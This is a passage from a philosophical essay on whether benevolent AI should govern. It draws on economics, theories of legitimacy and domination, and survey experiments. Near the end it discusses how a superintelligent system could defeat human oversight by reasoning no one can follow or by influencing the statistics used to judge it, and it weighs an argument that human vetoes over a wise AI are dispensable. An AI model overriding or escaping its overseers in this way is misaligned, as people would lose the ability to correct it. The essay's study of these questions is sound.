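A second experiment tested random inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has strict pollution limits but too few inspectors to enforce them everywhere. An inspector who can choose which plants to visit could take money to stay away, so choosing at random seems safer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) ran the experiment with the state regulator and reported it in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They randomly assigned 481 plants to extra inspections and kept 479 for comparison, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials. Each plant in the first group was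 due a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator had no say in which plants got these visits.

Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly, because the random visits caught fewer of the worst polluters than the visits the regulator chose. The regulator normally visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues built a model of how the regulator chose plants and used it to run simulations, in which inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

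The experiment compared the regulator's judgement with a lottery, so it provides little evidence about how well a good risk model would do. The regulator had poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Software with reliable readings from the chimneys might well do better than both methods. But the lottery ignored what the inspectors already knew, and that loss outweighed any benefit from preventing favours.

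The same researchers got a very different result in Gujarat when they studied private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid to report on the plants' pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* that this arrangement encouraged corruption and false reports, while independent auditors reported more accurately.

Digital systems can cut corruption too. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, tested a reform of a public work scheme in the Indian state of Bihar. Local officials had been receiving money based on forecasts, through several layers of administration. An electronic system bypassed some of those layers and released money only for documented spending. Spending fell, but a separate household survey found no drop in work done or wages received,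 so much of the money saved had probably never been reaching workers. Official records also listed fewer fake households, and local officials reported less personal wealth.

The auditing and Bihar payment reforms took away a particular opportunity to profit. Random inspection also took away room for judgement. An automated system could have either effect, depending on which part of an official's job it replaces.

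### Knowledge that the ruler does not have

Many honest officials who overpay don't know what a fair price is. Lotti and Spagnolo found that once Consip, Italy's central purchasing agency, had entered a market, even purchases made outside its agreements became 17.7% cheaper. Most of this saving came from less competent buyers and from complex goods such as laptops and projectors. The saving did not depend on whether a Consip agreement was still open, so sellers probably weren't cutting prices for fear that buyers would switch to Consip. Buyers had apparently learned from Consip's published prices.

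In that case a central agency knew something that scattered buyers did not. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that in an economy as a whole, the more serious problem is that central planners lack knowledge other people have. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he replied to economists who believed that a central board could plan production. A board that knew every resource, technique and preference could calculate the best plan, but nobody has all these facts. They are scattered among millions of people, such as a shipper who knows which boats are about to sail half empty, and many are out of date before anyone could report them.

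Hayek thought that prices let people act on facts they don't know. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and users economise without needing to know why. To do as well, a planner would have to find out about the lost supply and every user's alternatives, and good intentions would not provide that information.

Oskar Lange, an economist who favoured planning, wrote in 1967 that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. This addresses the calculation, which Hayek had granted for the sake of argument, but not how the planner gets the facts. Modern AI can help collect them by reading invoices, letters and sensor data as they arrive, and it could interview a million people about their circumstances. A government can now gather some knowledge that was once too scattered or too informal to collect.

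Two difficulties remain even with excellent data. First, some facts do not exist until people try something. A hospital may not know whether its staff can cope with a new rota until they have worked it for a month, and records of the old rota will not tell it. Second, citizens and companies have private interests even if the ruler has none. A factory owner whose fines depend on emissions readings has a reason to tamper with the sensor, and a better model trained on the false readings would reproduce the error.

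So AI should help most with the knowledge problem where facts are stable and easy to measure, and people have no reason to hide them. Hayek's case for markets is also weaker for services such as disability benefits, which have no useful market price. His argument is still a reason to leave some decisions to people close to the facts, as the Gujarat regulator's choice of plants illustrates.

### Promises that a benevolent ruler would break

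A ruler who knows everything relevant can still fail by doing what is best at each moment. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People realise that a government that cares about residents will protect the houses once they are there, so they build anyway. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the plan that is best in advance is no longer best when it has to be carried out.

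Inflation is the standard mathematical example. Suppose a planner chooses inflation, π, after people have formed an expectation, πe, and written it into their wage contracts. Each point of inflation above that expectation raises output by one point. The planner would like output to be k points above its normal level, and for a public-spirited reason: taxes, say, discourage people from working as much as would be good for everyone. The planner chooses π to minimise society's loss:

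π² + λ(π − πe − k)²

The first term is the harm from inflation. The second is the harm from missing the output goal, and λ is the weight on that harm. Setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives the planner's best choice for any expectation:

π = λ(πe + k) / (1 + λ)

Let λ = 0.5 and k = 4, and suppose the planner promises zero inflation. If people believe the promise, πe is 0 and the planner's best choice is inflation of 1.33. Breaking the promise reduces the loss from 8 to 5.33, so a benevolent planner breaks it.

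But people can do the same calculation, so they will expect the one inflation rate at which the planner has no reason to surprise them. Setting π equal to πe in the formula gives π = λk, which is 2 rather than zero. Since everyone expects this inflation, it does not raise output.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding promise | 0 | 0 | 0² + 0.5 × 4² = 8 |
| People believe a promise that the planner breaks | 0 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
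| Planner has discretion and people expect it | 2 | 2 | 2² + 0.5 × 4² = 12 |

Society ends up with a loss of 12 instead of 8, even though the planner wanted only to help. The result is worse if the planner cares more about output. When λ is 1, discretion produces inflation of 4 and a loss of 32, compared with a loss of 16 under a binding promise. For this reason, the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint central bankers who dislike inflation more than the public does.

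How much this matters in practice is open to dispute. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, objected that real central bankers don't try to push output above its normal level. If he is right, k is zero and the problem disappears. A planner who deals with the same public for years may also keep promises to protect its reputation. The example also leaves out a drawback of binding promises, which is that they prevent a sensible response to a war or a banking crisis.

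The same temptation arises in ordinary administration. A tax office that announces a final amnesty for unpaid tax will have good reason to offer another a few years later, and taxpayers who foresee this will delay paying. Software could help by refusing late applications without exception. But the promise would last only as long as nobody could change the program, and a government needs to be able to change it to correct mistakes.

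### One goal and several offices

Governments also consist of many people who decide separately. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), studied groups whose members want the same result but have different information. Each member acts on what they know, following a rule such as "pay if you hear of an urgent case". Marschak and Radner asked which set of rules gives the group the best average result, and which information is worth passing on.

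A team can do badly without any conflict of interest. In an invented example, a household is about to be evicted over £1,000 of unpaid rent, and the eviction would cost the public £10,000. Either the housing office or the benefits office could pay the rent. Each office learns of such a household half the time, independently of the other, and does not know whether the other has heard.

If both offices pay whenever they hear of a case, they pay twice for a quarter of households and miss another quarter. The average cost is £3,500 per household (0.25 × £10,000 + 0.5 × £1,000 + 0.25 × £2,000). Letting only the housing office pay would end the double payments but raise the cost to £5,500, because that office doesn't hear about half of the households. If the offices share information and only one pays, the cost falls to £3,250.

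Sharing information is therefore worth £250 per household. If it cost more than that, a selfless government would do better to accept some double payments. Putting a copy of the same AI model in each office would not help unless the copies could share information. Even a single system with access to both offices' files would miss the quarter of households that neither office had heard about.

There is some evidence that cooperation matters in real agencies. In *Buyer Quality and Procurement Outcomes*, Spagnolo, Decarolis and colleagues combined US federal purchasing records with staff surveys. Of the qualities they examined, how cooperative staff felt their unit was best predicted how well it handled purchasing, followed by appropriate incentives. The direction of cause is uncertain, since people may also feel more cooperative when their unit is doing well.

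### How much selflessness would fix

Selfless officials would not take bribes, favour party donors or falsify audits. On the Italian figures, that would remove about a sixth of the waste in buying standard goods. The full benefit could be larger, because many government rules exist to prevent corruption, and the red tape they create counts as passive waste.

In *Public Procurement in Law and Practice*, Bosio, Djankov and colleagues (2022) asked professionals in 187 countries how their government would handle a hypothetical $2.5 million road-resurfacing contract. Stricter procurement laws were associated with better results in countries with low administrative capacity, but with worse results where capacity was high. The comparison cannot establish cause, but their model offers a plausible explanation. A rule that forces officials to accept the lowest bid prevents a corrupt official from excluding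 a good company in return for a bribe, but it also prevents an honest official from excluding a company that builds bad roads.

A government with selfless officials could drop such rules and benefit from their judgement, but only if it knew they were selfless. Otherwise it would have to keep checking them as if they might be corrupt, and accept the delays. The same applies to an AI system whose motives nobody can verify.

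Premise 1 is therefore too strong as a general claim, although private interest may well be the main problem in some countries and for some kinds of spending. Selfless rulers would still lack information, be tempted to break useful promises and get in the way of one another's work. They could also disagree about what the public good requires (see "Who sets the goals, and how a policy becomes a target").

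## What gives a decision-maker the right to decide

According to premise 4, better decisions are enough to justify giving a machine power. People who call a decision-maker legitimate can mean three things. They may mean that it has lawful authority, because the law gives it the power to decide, or that it has perceived legitimacy, because the public believes it has the right to decide. They may also mean that it actually has that right, which is legitimacy proper and the only one of the three that bears directly on premise 4.

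### Law, belief and right

Lawful authority is the easiest to check. German tax offices have it for fully automated assessments because a statute allows them. A statute is not always enough, however. The Netherlands had passed legislation for SyRI, a system that combined government data to find likely welfare fraud. The District Court of The Hague held that the legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because people could not see or foresee well enough how the system would intrude on them. *The contractual vacuum*, an article on how public bodies buy AI, discusses this ruling alongside a British one, in which the Court of Appeal found a police force's use of facial recognition unlawful.

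A court can uphold a system that lacks legitimacy in the strict sense. Officials in apartheid South Africa had lawful authority to enforce the pass laws, which restricted where Black people could live and work, but few people today would say they had the right to enforce them.

Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide. The sociologist Max Weber argued that every system of authority rests on people's belief in it, and social scientists have mostly studied legitimacy in this sense. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers about automated decisions often confuse this belief with the right itself. One of their examples is the technology researcher danah boyd, who wrote that data's legitimacy comes from a shared belief that the data are sound and fit for use. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that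 it is often unclear whether such writers have confused the two or are just more interested in the beliefs.

They also criticise writers who treat fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency as legitimacy. These are standards for how someone uses power, and whether they should have that power is a prior question. For example, an auditor might show that a fraud model treats men and women alike. The finding is useful, but the auditor has assumed that the agency has the right to score them.

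Public belief can also be wrong. Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because software looks objective, companies often keep its workings secret, and people stop questioning a service once they use it every day.

Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a relation between those who exercise power through a system and those subject to it. An agency may already have the right to make a decision, so they do not think every new program needs fresh authorisation. The problem arises when automation changes an agency's power or gives power to a newcomer. When American judges began to use COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk before trial, its maker Northpointe gained influence over who stayed in jail, though nobody had elected or appointed the company to make such decisions.

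### A tax system that nobody can explain

Premise 4 itself is easier to test with an invented case. Suppose a country lets software set its income tax rates and allowances. Over ten years the software has raised the money the government needs, with less poverty and less harm to employment than under any budget parliament ever passed. Like Sætra's decision box, it does not show how it reaches its answers, so nobody can explain why the top rate is 43% or why it cut the allowance for married couples.

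The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers what looks like the best argument that people should obey a decision-maker. His service conception of authority, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), holds that authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. Under its main test, the normal justification thesis, a decision-maker has authority over a person if that person would probably act better on their own reasons by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. Raz adds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to its subjects. The subjects should let a directive replace their own weighing of those reasons, rather than treat it as one more consideration.

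A resident of the invented country has good reason to pay a fair share towards schools and hospitals. But to work out that share, the resident would need to know what everyone else earns and pays, and how they would react to different rates. Most people would probably also err in their own favour. If the software's rates are closer to fair than the resident's own estimate, the resident does better by paying the bill than by redoing the calculation. Raz's test does not require an authority to be human or elected, or to give reasons.

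Even so, the service conception supports the software less firmly than it first seems to. Raz's test compares following an authority with relying on one's own judgement. Parliament's tax law could pass it too, since a resident without any tax law would hardly know what to pay. So even if the software's rates are better than parliament's, it does not follow that people should obey the software while parliament's law is in force. Raz also thought that authority could vary from person to person. The government's judgement on drug safety might not bind an expert pharmacologist, for example, but taxes have to bind everyone, including accountants and economists.

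Opacity can also hide large mistakes. In a later essay, Raz argued that people must have a reliable way to know who has authority over them, and ten years of good results might be enough for that. But Raz also discussed whether people should disregard an authority's clear mistakes, and pointed out that a clear mistake is not the same as a large one. In a long sum, a trivial slip may be obvious at a glance, while an error of thousands may stay hidden until someone checks the working line by line. The tax software provides no working to check, so residents would notice a tax rate of 140% but could miss one that was ten points too high.

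Raz added the condition that the test does not apply to matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly, such as choosing a spouse. If a political community's choice of how to tax itself is also such a matter, the software would lack authority even if it set perfect rates. But Raz had individuals in mind, so extending the condition to a community requires a separate argument.

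### Being right and being boss

The political philosopher David Estlund gave the best-known reply to the old argument for rule by the wise. The argument holds that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know better than others which ones they are, and that those people should therefore rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but that doesn't give the doctor the right to decide what the patient eats.

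Estlund's alternative is an acceptability requirement: someone may exercise power over others only if there is a justification for it that all qualified points of view could accept. "Qualified" excludes people with crazy or vicious views, since otherwise any bigot could veto any law. Estlund does not give a complete list of what disqualifies a view.

In the tax case, a resident could admit that the software has reduced poverty but refuse to accept it as the judge of how much married couples should pay, without being crazy or vicious. A defender of the software could reply that its results are public, and that anyone can check them without knowing how it works. Estlund considered a similar reply in defence of giving educated people extra votes. The educated might share biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good, and someone can reasonably suspect this without being able to name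 the bias. The same suspicion seems reasonable about software that nobody can explain. It would become less reasonable as the record grew longer, provided that people agreed on what counted as a good result. They would probably agree about arithmetic errors in tax bills, but they wouldn't agree about whether to favour families or savers, so a longer record wouldn't settle the objection on that question.

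A weakness of the requirement is that it depends heavily on who counts as qualified. A supporter of the software could call its critics superstitious and exclude them. Democracy also has to meet the requirement, even though some thoughtful people distrust majorities. Estlund thinks it does, because it does better than choosing at random and does not rank some citizens' judgement above others'. The quality of decisions is therefore part of Estlund's case for democracy, but it can't establish a right to rule on its own.

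### An equal say

Other philosophers base the right to decide on equality. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people disagree about justice, make mistakes and tend to see the common good in terms of their own interests. He thinks a government in these conditions must treat its citizens as equals in a way they can see, and that only an equal say in making the law can achieve this. The tax software might weigh everyone's interests equally, but the residents would have to take that on trust.

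Equal influence can't fully explain what gives a decision-maker the right to decide. Estlund points out that tossing a coin between two laws also gives every citizen equal influence, because no one has any. People who value an equal say want some influence over the result, and most also want a procedure in which arguments can affect it.

In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman tests views about what makes rule legitimate by imagining a ruler called the algocrat. It has read everything in digital form and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. He argues that instrumentalists, who value democracy only for its results, would have to regard handing power to the algocrat as a moral obligation if it really did govern better and nobody could hack or manipulate it.

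The common egalitarian argument that giving some people more power than others marks them as superior is also hard to apply to this case, because the algocrat is not a member of society, enjoys no privileges, and everyone is equally subject to it. Lechterman suggests that self-determination may offer a better objection. People governed by the algocrat could not see the laws as their own work, and might feel alienated even from laws that served them well. Lechterman admits that it is unclear how much this matters, and that many people might tolerate it in exchange for much less injustice.

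The argument from equality is stronger against systems that people build, because whoever specifies in the tax software how much unemployment is worth accepting for a given fall in poverty has far more influence than a voter.

Citizens could also use their equal say to adopt the software, just as parliaments already leave interest rates to central banks. Much then depends on whether citizens can take the power back. If parliament can reject the software's rates or repeal the arrangement by an ordinary vote, citizens still have their say, and the software's record is a good reason to keep it. If the arrangement is permanent, the people who voted for it have also decided for everyone who comes of age later.

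Stone and Mittelstadt reach a compatible view by comparing three possible sources of legitimacy for automated decisions. Consent often fails because people rarely understand these systems and usually can't refuse them, and a taxpayer certainly can't. Justification by reasons that everyone could accept has a role but leaves many questions open. They are cautiously optimistic about the third source, democratic authorisation. If they are right, premise 4 is false as it stands, because the right to decide comes from a parliament's delegation, and better decisions only give the parliament a reason to delegate.

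### Danaher's threat of algocracy

A parliament could properly authorise the tax software and still leave citizens with rates that nobody understands. Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that this would itself damage legitimacy. By "algocracy" Danaher means a system of government in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions, and so structure and limit what people can do within it, though humans may still formally be in charge. Danaher's concern is opacity, meaning that people cannot understand the basis for decisions, rather than privacy or secret data collection.

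The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
- Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
- This reliance is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher supports the first premise by appealing to moral equality. Danaher thinks a tax authority tells people too little if it says only that its software picks out likely evaders, because an authority that can coerce people owes them a chance to examine and criticise the factors it relies on. They need to understand more than the software's general purpose, though not every line of code.

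Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. Software assigns each item to wherever there is space on the shelves, so very different products end up side by side. Workers know that the aim is efficiency, but they can't find anything without directions from the software. Danaher expects something similar in government because trade secrets and official secrecy protect many systems, machine learning produces models that their own programmers struggle to interpret, and agencies build new programs on top of old ones until no one person understands the whole.

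Danaher argues that rule by an elite of programmers would also be illegitimate, and that even the programmers do not understand some systems. He is responding to the objection that the real threat comes from the experts who design the systems.

The second premise is open to doubt. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* points out that many systems use simple models that people can read, such as decision trees, and that some methods for explaining individual outputs of complex models are promising. This weakens the premise as a generalisation but doesn't affect its application to the tax software. Explanations can also fail to give citizens much power. Two popular remedies are to publish information about the system and to tell people what change in their circumstances would have changed the result. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that both still leave citizens dependent on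 experts and officials, and wants explanations that help the public scrutinise those in power.

Danaher does not recommend getting rid of such systems. Understaffed tax offices can use them to catch evasion that would otherwise deprive public services of money, and careful designers might make them less biased than officials. Danaher judges legitimacy by both procedures and results, so opacity counts against a system but does not by itself make it illegitimate.

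In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) replies that this argument is too simple. Volkov agrees that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only by causing someone to violate rights or duties. For instance, an opaque ruler may fail in a duty to justify decisions to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that standards developed for human rulers apply less strongly to algorithms, and that critics of algocracy need new arguments.

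The claim about how opacity does harm is persuasive. English juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and most people accept this because the trial is public and the defendant can appeal. Or imagine two countries with the same inexplicable tax software. In one, a tribunal can correct a wrong bill and parliament can reject the rates. In the other, nobody can do either. The second government has a much weaker claim to obedience because of what its citizens can no longer do. Danaher could reply that citizens are also owed understanding. The two sides would then agree about most cases and differ mainly over whether opacity is wrong in itself or because of its effects.

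A government can rely much less on the claim that algorithms escape these duties. A tax office must still give reasons after it installs software that has no duties of its own. If the software makes giving reasons impossible, the office has failed in its duty by choosing that software. Volkov's point therefore applies only to an algorithm that governs with no public body responsible for it.

Even there, it doesn't show that the algorithm has a right to rule, and Volkov doesn't say that it does. A storm has no duties to the people it harms, but nobody thinks it has authority over them. If the algocrat can't have duties to anyone, it is at least doubtful that anyone can owe it obedience. The people who gave it power also had duties, arguably including a duty to leave their fellow citizens with someone who would answer to them.

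### What people say they would accept

Researchers can measure perceived legitimacy directly. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel took part in an online experiment about the European Union's budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending. Some were told that EU politicians had made the decision alone, as they do now. Others were told that an algorithm would decide alone, or that politicians would choose among an algorithm's proposals. Participants rated the process on five-point scales. The table shows how ratings differed from those for politicians deciding alone.

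| | Algorithm alone | Algorithm proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can take part and influence the decision | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| The process is fair and appropriate | −0.35 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| The process will reach its goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Acceptance of the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 (not significant) |

The spending was the same in every version, so the lower acceptance of the algorithm's budget must come from how people thought it was made. The researchers expected participants to rate the algorithm as better at reaching the goals, but participants rated it worse. The politicians also scored low on citizens' influence, at about 1.9 out of 5. The sample was not representative, and 59% of participants had been through higher education.

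Two of the same researchers returned to the subject with a better sample. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports an experiment on where to put wind turbines, with 1,205 Germans recruited in 2022 to match the population in age, gender and education. Either an AI system or a citizens' council proposed the sites, and a public authority made the final decision in both cases. Participants rated the AI version 0.23 points lower for citizens' influence, but the experiment found no detectable difference in perceived fairness, expected results or acceptance. Warning participants that energy had become a weapon in an economic conflict did not change how the two versions compared.

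The gap of 0.23 may be due as much to the council as to the AI. Germany does not routinely use citizens' councils to site turbines, so the human version gave people more say than they normally get. There was also no version in which AI decided alone. Together, the two experiments suggest that Germans mind AI much less when officials keep the final decision, though they still feel they have less influence.

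Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied trust and a sense of control in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Both are related to perceived legitimacy but distinct from it. The researchers showed 1,201 people in the UK short descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. Compared with descriptions of officials doing the work, descriptions of helpful AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but also increased the feeling of losing control by 0.36 points.

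Other participants read about the benefits and one of three drawbacks: the state could become dependent on AI, people could not properly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them. Trust fell below the level for human officials. The share who felt a loss of control rose from 45% with officials to 82% among those who read about dependence. These effects are large, but participants did not read about comparable drawbacks of human officials, so some of the drop in trust may be a reaction to bad news of any kind.

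Surveys without an experiment give mixed results, partly because they ask different questions. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 31% of Britons and over 75% of Chinese respondents. Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which only about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. *Democracy and AI*, CIP's review of the year, reports that 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome, which is closer to premise 4.

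People may also vote differently from how they answer surveys. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) mentions a study in which more than 60% of respondents would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. It contrasts this with Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, where a candidate ran as an "AI mayor". Support fell in later elections, and in 2022 the candidate received 516 votes.

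These figures can't show whether the tax software has a right to set anyone's taxes. Someone who calls it illegitimate is making a claim about the software and the people behind it, and can maintain that claim while knowing that most of the public disagrees. The figures also leave out why people approve. A participant who accepts an algorithm's budget because "computers don't make mistakes" has a bad reason, but their approval counts as much in the average as approval given for a good reason.

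Perceived legitimacy can also change while the decision stays the same. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and a visual display shows them alongside predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment, 181 people faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, and those who had used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate. They may have learned something relevant about their fellow citizens' reasons. But a slick presentation could have a similar effect without teaching them anything, and a rise in the ratings would not show which had happened.

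Public acceptance still matters in practice. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, explicitly uses "legitimacy" to mean public belief, and warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis if people did not recognise its authority. Raz would also see a problem, since an authority can hardly coordinate people who ignore it. Objections raised in surveys can also be sound, and a government should examine them. But a survey response does not authorise anything. If 60% of residents told a pollster they wanted the tax software, parliament would have a good reason to debate the idea and put it to a vote.

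## Why control matters even when the ruler is benevolent

Suppose parliament does debate the tax software, adopts it, and then gives up the power to repeal it. Even if the software always sets sensible rates, the residents may have lost some of their freedom, according to a theory that the philosopher Philip Pettit has developed since the 1990s.

### The kindly master

If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, an enslaved man whose kind master leaves him alone is largely free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry points out two odd consequences of this view. He would be freer than a man with a cruel master, although the law gives both masters the same rights. He would also become freer as he learned to keep his master in a good mood.

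Pettit concludes that a man with a master is unfree because the master could interfere, whether or not he ever does. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes him as writing that open doors are not enough for freedom if a doorkeeper could shut them with little or no trouble. He uses the word "domination" for being subject to such a power. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) counts as interference removing an option, penalizing it, lying about it, or threatening any of these. Domination is most serious when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking freely or managing one's own affairs. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A benefits claimant who doesn't dare point out an official's mistake, because that official could stop the payments, lacks this protection even if the official would never do it.

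Power that answers to the people under it does not dominate them. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, even if she pleads for it sooner. Bob can refuse her, but he does so on her instructions. Pettit thinks a state can be in roughly Bob's position if its citizens share control of it through elections, courts and protest. If that state then builds a prison next door to one of them, that person has good reason to blame bad luck rather than a hostile official.

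### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this theory to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Many people who worry about such AI want to make sure that it cares about human welfare. Sparrow thinks this would make people its pets, since the pets of kind owners are still pets. The argument runs roughly as follows:

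1. An agent that can interfere in people's choices at will dominates them and makes them unfree, even if it never interferes.
2. Its power is not "at will" only if people can contest what it does and stop it.
3. People could not stop a superintelligent AI, however friendly it was.
4. A friendly superintelligent AI would therefore dominate people.

The argument also applies to an AI that consulted people and carried out their wishes, because it would listen only as long as it wanted to. Sparrow says the same of an AI guaranteed never to want to harm anyone, since it still could if it wanted to. That conclusion seems hasty, because if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to harm anyone, it is hard to see in what sense it could interfere at will. Sparrow accepts that such a limit would preserve human freedom, but doubts that anyone could impose one on a superintelligence. Such a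 limit would also fix the machine's idea of human interests, so any mistake in that idea would be permanent.

Critics of premise 1 point to parents and carers, who have great power over people they love. The usual reply is that domination can be one bad feature of a good relationship. Laws against child abuse reduced parents' power without making family life worse. This reply preserves the claim that people lose some freedom under a kindly ruler, but it also means that other benefits might outweigh the loss. Sparrow accepts that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, though the benefits would have to be spectacular.

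Premise 3 is a prediction about machines that can outwit anyone who tries to restrain them. It doesn't apply to the tax software, which somebody could switch off. If that software dominates anyone, it must do so in some other way.

### Can something without a will dominate?

*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues that automation can make people freer, because domination requires an agent with a will and ordinary software has none. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has some power over everyone on the street. A speed camera, by contrast, works the same way whether or not drivers are polite to it.

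One objection is that software carries out the will of whoever controls it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that a general rule set in advance still leaves officials less power than case-by-case decisions do. They add that the system would not simply transmit officials' wishes if elected representatives introduced it, people could contest its decisions, and it relied only on factors everyone could accept. These conditions are demanding. A rule set in advance also limits officials less if the operator can easily change it. ICE needed only one edit to stop its detention software from recommending release.

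Some philosophers think domination doesn't require a dominator, because laws and customs can give a group lower standing without anyone intending it. Maas's *Making Sense of Digital Domination* stays closer to Pettit's account but still concludes that some innocent-looking AI systems dominate citizens, whose basic liberties increasingly depend on these systems.

The objection that machines have no will is weaker for more advanced AI. Sparks and Jayaram make an exception in a footnote for AI with something equivalent to a will. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its own representation of them. He has people and organisations in mind, but his definition doesn't require feelings. He adds that an agent must know it has a power in order to dominate with it. A formula that scores benefit claims would fail both tests, so the potential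 dominator is whoever sets the threshold. An AI agent that makes plans and understands its own position might pass them, so it may need to be considered as a potential dominator along with its operator.

### Whether a say matters only for its results

Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that taking part in government is valuable only because it leads to good decisions. He draws a comparison with representative democracy, and adds that few people object to denying children the vote and that nobody wants a public vote on which cancer treatments to develop.

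In all three comparisons, the delegation or exclusion has limits. Voters can dismiss their representatives. Children grow up and get the vote, and meanwhile courts can remove them from abusive parents. Cancer researchers depend on funders and regulators who can stop a trial. So the examples show that people needn't make every decision themselves, but not that they could do without a way to withdraw the power.

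His argument about scale is harder to answer. If the future contains vast numbers of digital minds that can suffer, and AI would take their interests more seriously than humans would, billions of them might benefit for each human who lost a say. Someone who agrees with Pettit can admit that this could outweigh the loss of freedom. But the calculation depends on AI rulers being as good as he hopes, and people would need a way to find out if they weren't.

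He also compares a human veto over a wise AI to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. A beginner's veto would make Carlsen play worse. But chess has agreed rules and an undisputed result, and nobody doubts that Carlsen is trying to win. A veto over a government also protects people in case the government has misunderstood what they want.

### A veto that people cannot judge when to use

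A veto is much less useful if the people who hold it can't tell when something has gone wrong. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always tacitly assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To test the assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a single constitutional task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the system, and its authority needs periodic renewal. Rost also assumes that the system sincerely tries to do its job.

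Legislators can oversee a central bank because they can compare inflation with the target, question the governor with help from staff economists, and appoint a replacement. Rost's system might give reasons that no human could follow even with full access to its workings. That would be worse than secrecy, which a court could in principle end. People could try to judge the system by its results, but it might change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it. It might also be able to influence the statistics used to judge it.

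Rost's most useful observation is that checks which normally work independently could all fail at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court, an auditor and a parliamentary committee each miss 20% of a system's serious errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of those errors (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) will get past all three. If they all miss the same errors because none of them can follow the system's reasoning, 20% will get past.

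A legal power to dismiss the system still protects people against harms they can recognise, such as a famine or an unpaid pension, even if they don't understand the policy that caused them. It does little about harms they can't recognise. Rost also notes that several systems with different aims might check one another, though people would then need some reason to trust those systems.

### Popper's question

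The philosopher Karl Popper thought political theory should ask how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. Popper (1988) returns to this question in *From the archives*, an article for The Economist. He thought political theory since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule, a question later writers answered with the wise, the people or the workers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry traces his politics to his view that scientists make progress by looking for mistakes in their theories, since no source of knowledge is infallible.

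Popper's question still matters when the ruler is good, because people have to choose a ruler before they can be sure it is good, and a ruler that means well can still do great damage through ignorance. A good ruler would also have reason to want its subjects to be able to correct it, since it would care about the harm its mistakes did to them.

Voters sometimes vote out a good government, but they can usually bring it back at the next election. People who discover that an irremovable ruler is bad have no such remedy. Popper's answer therefore doesn't depend on voters being wise.

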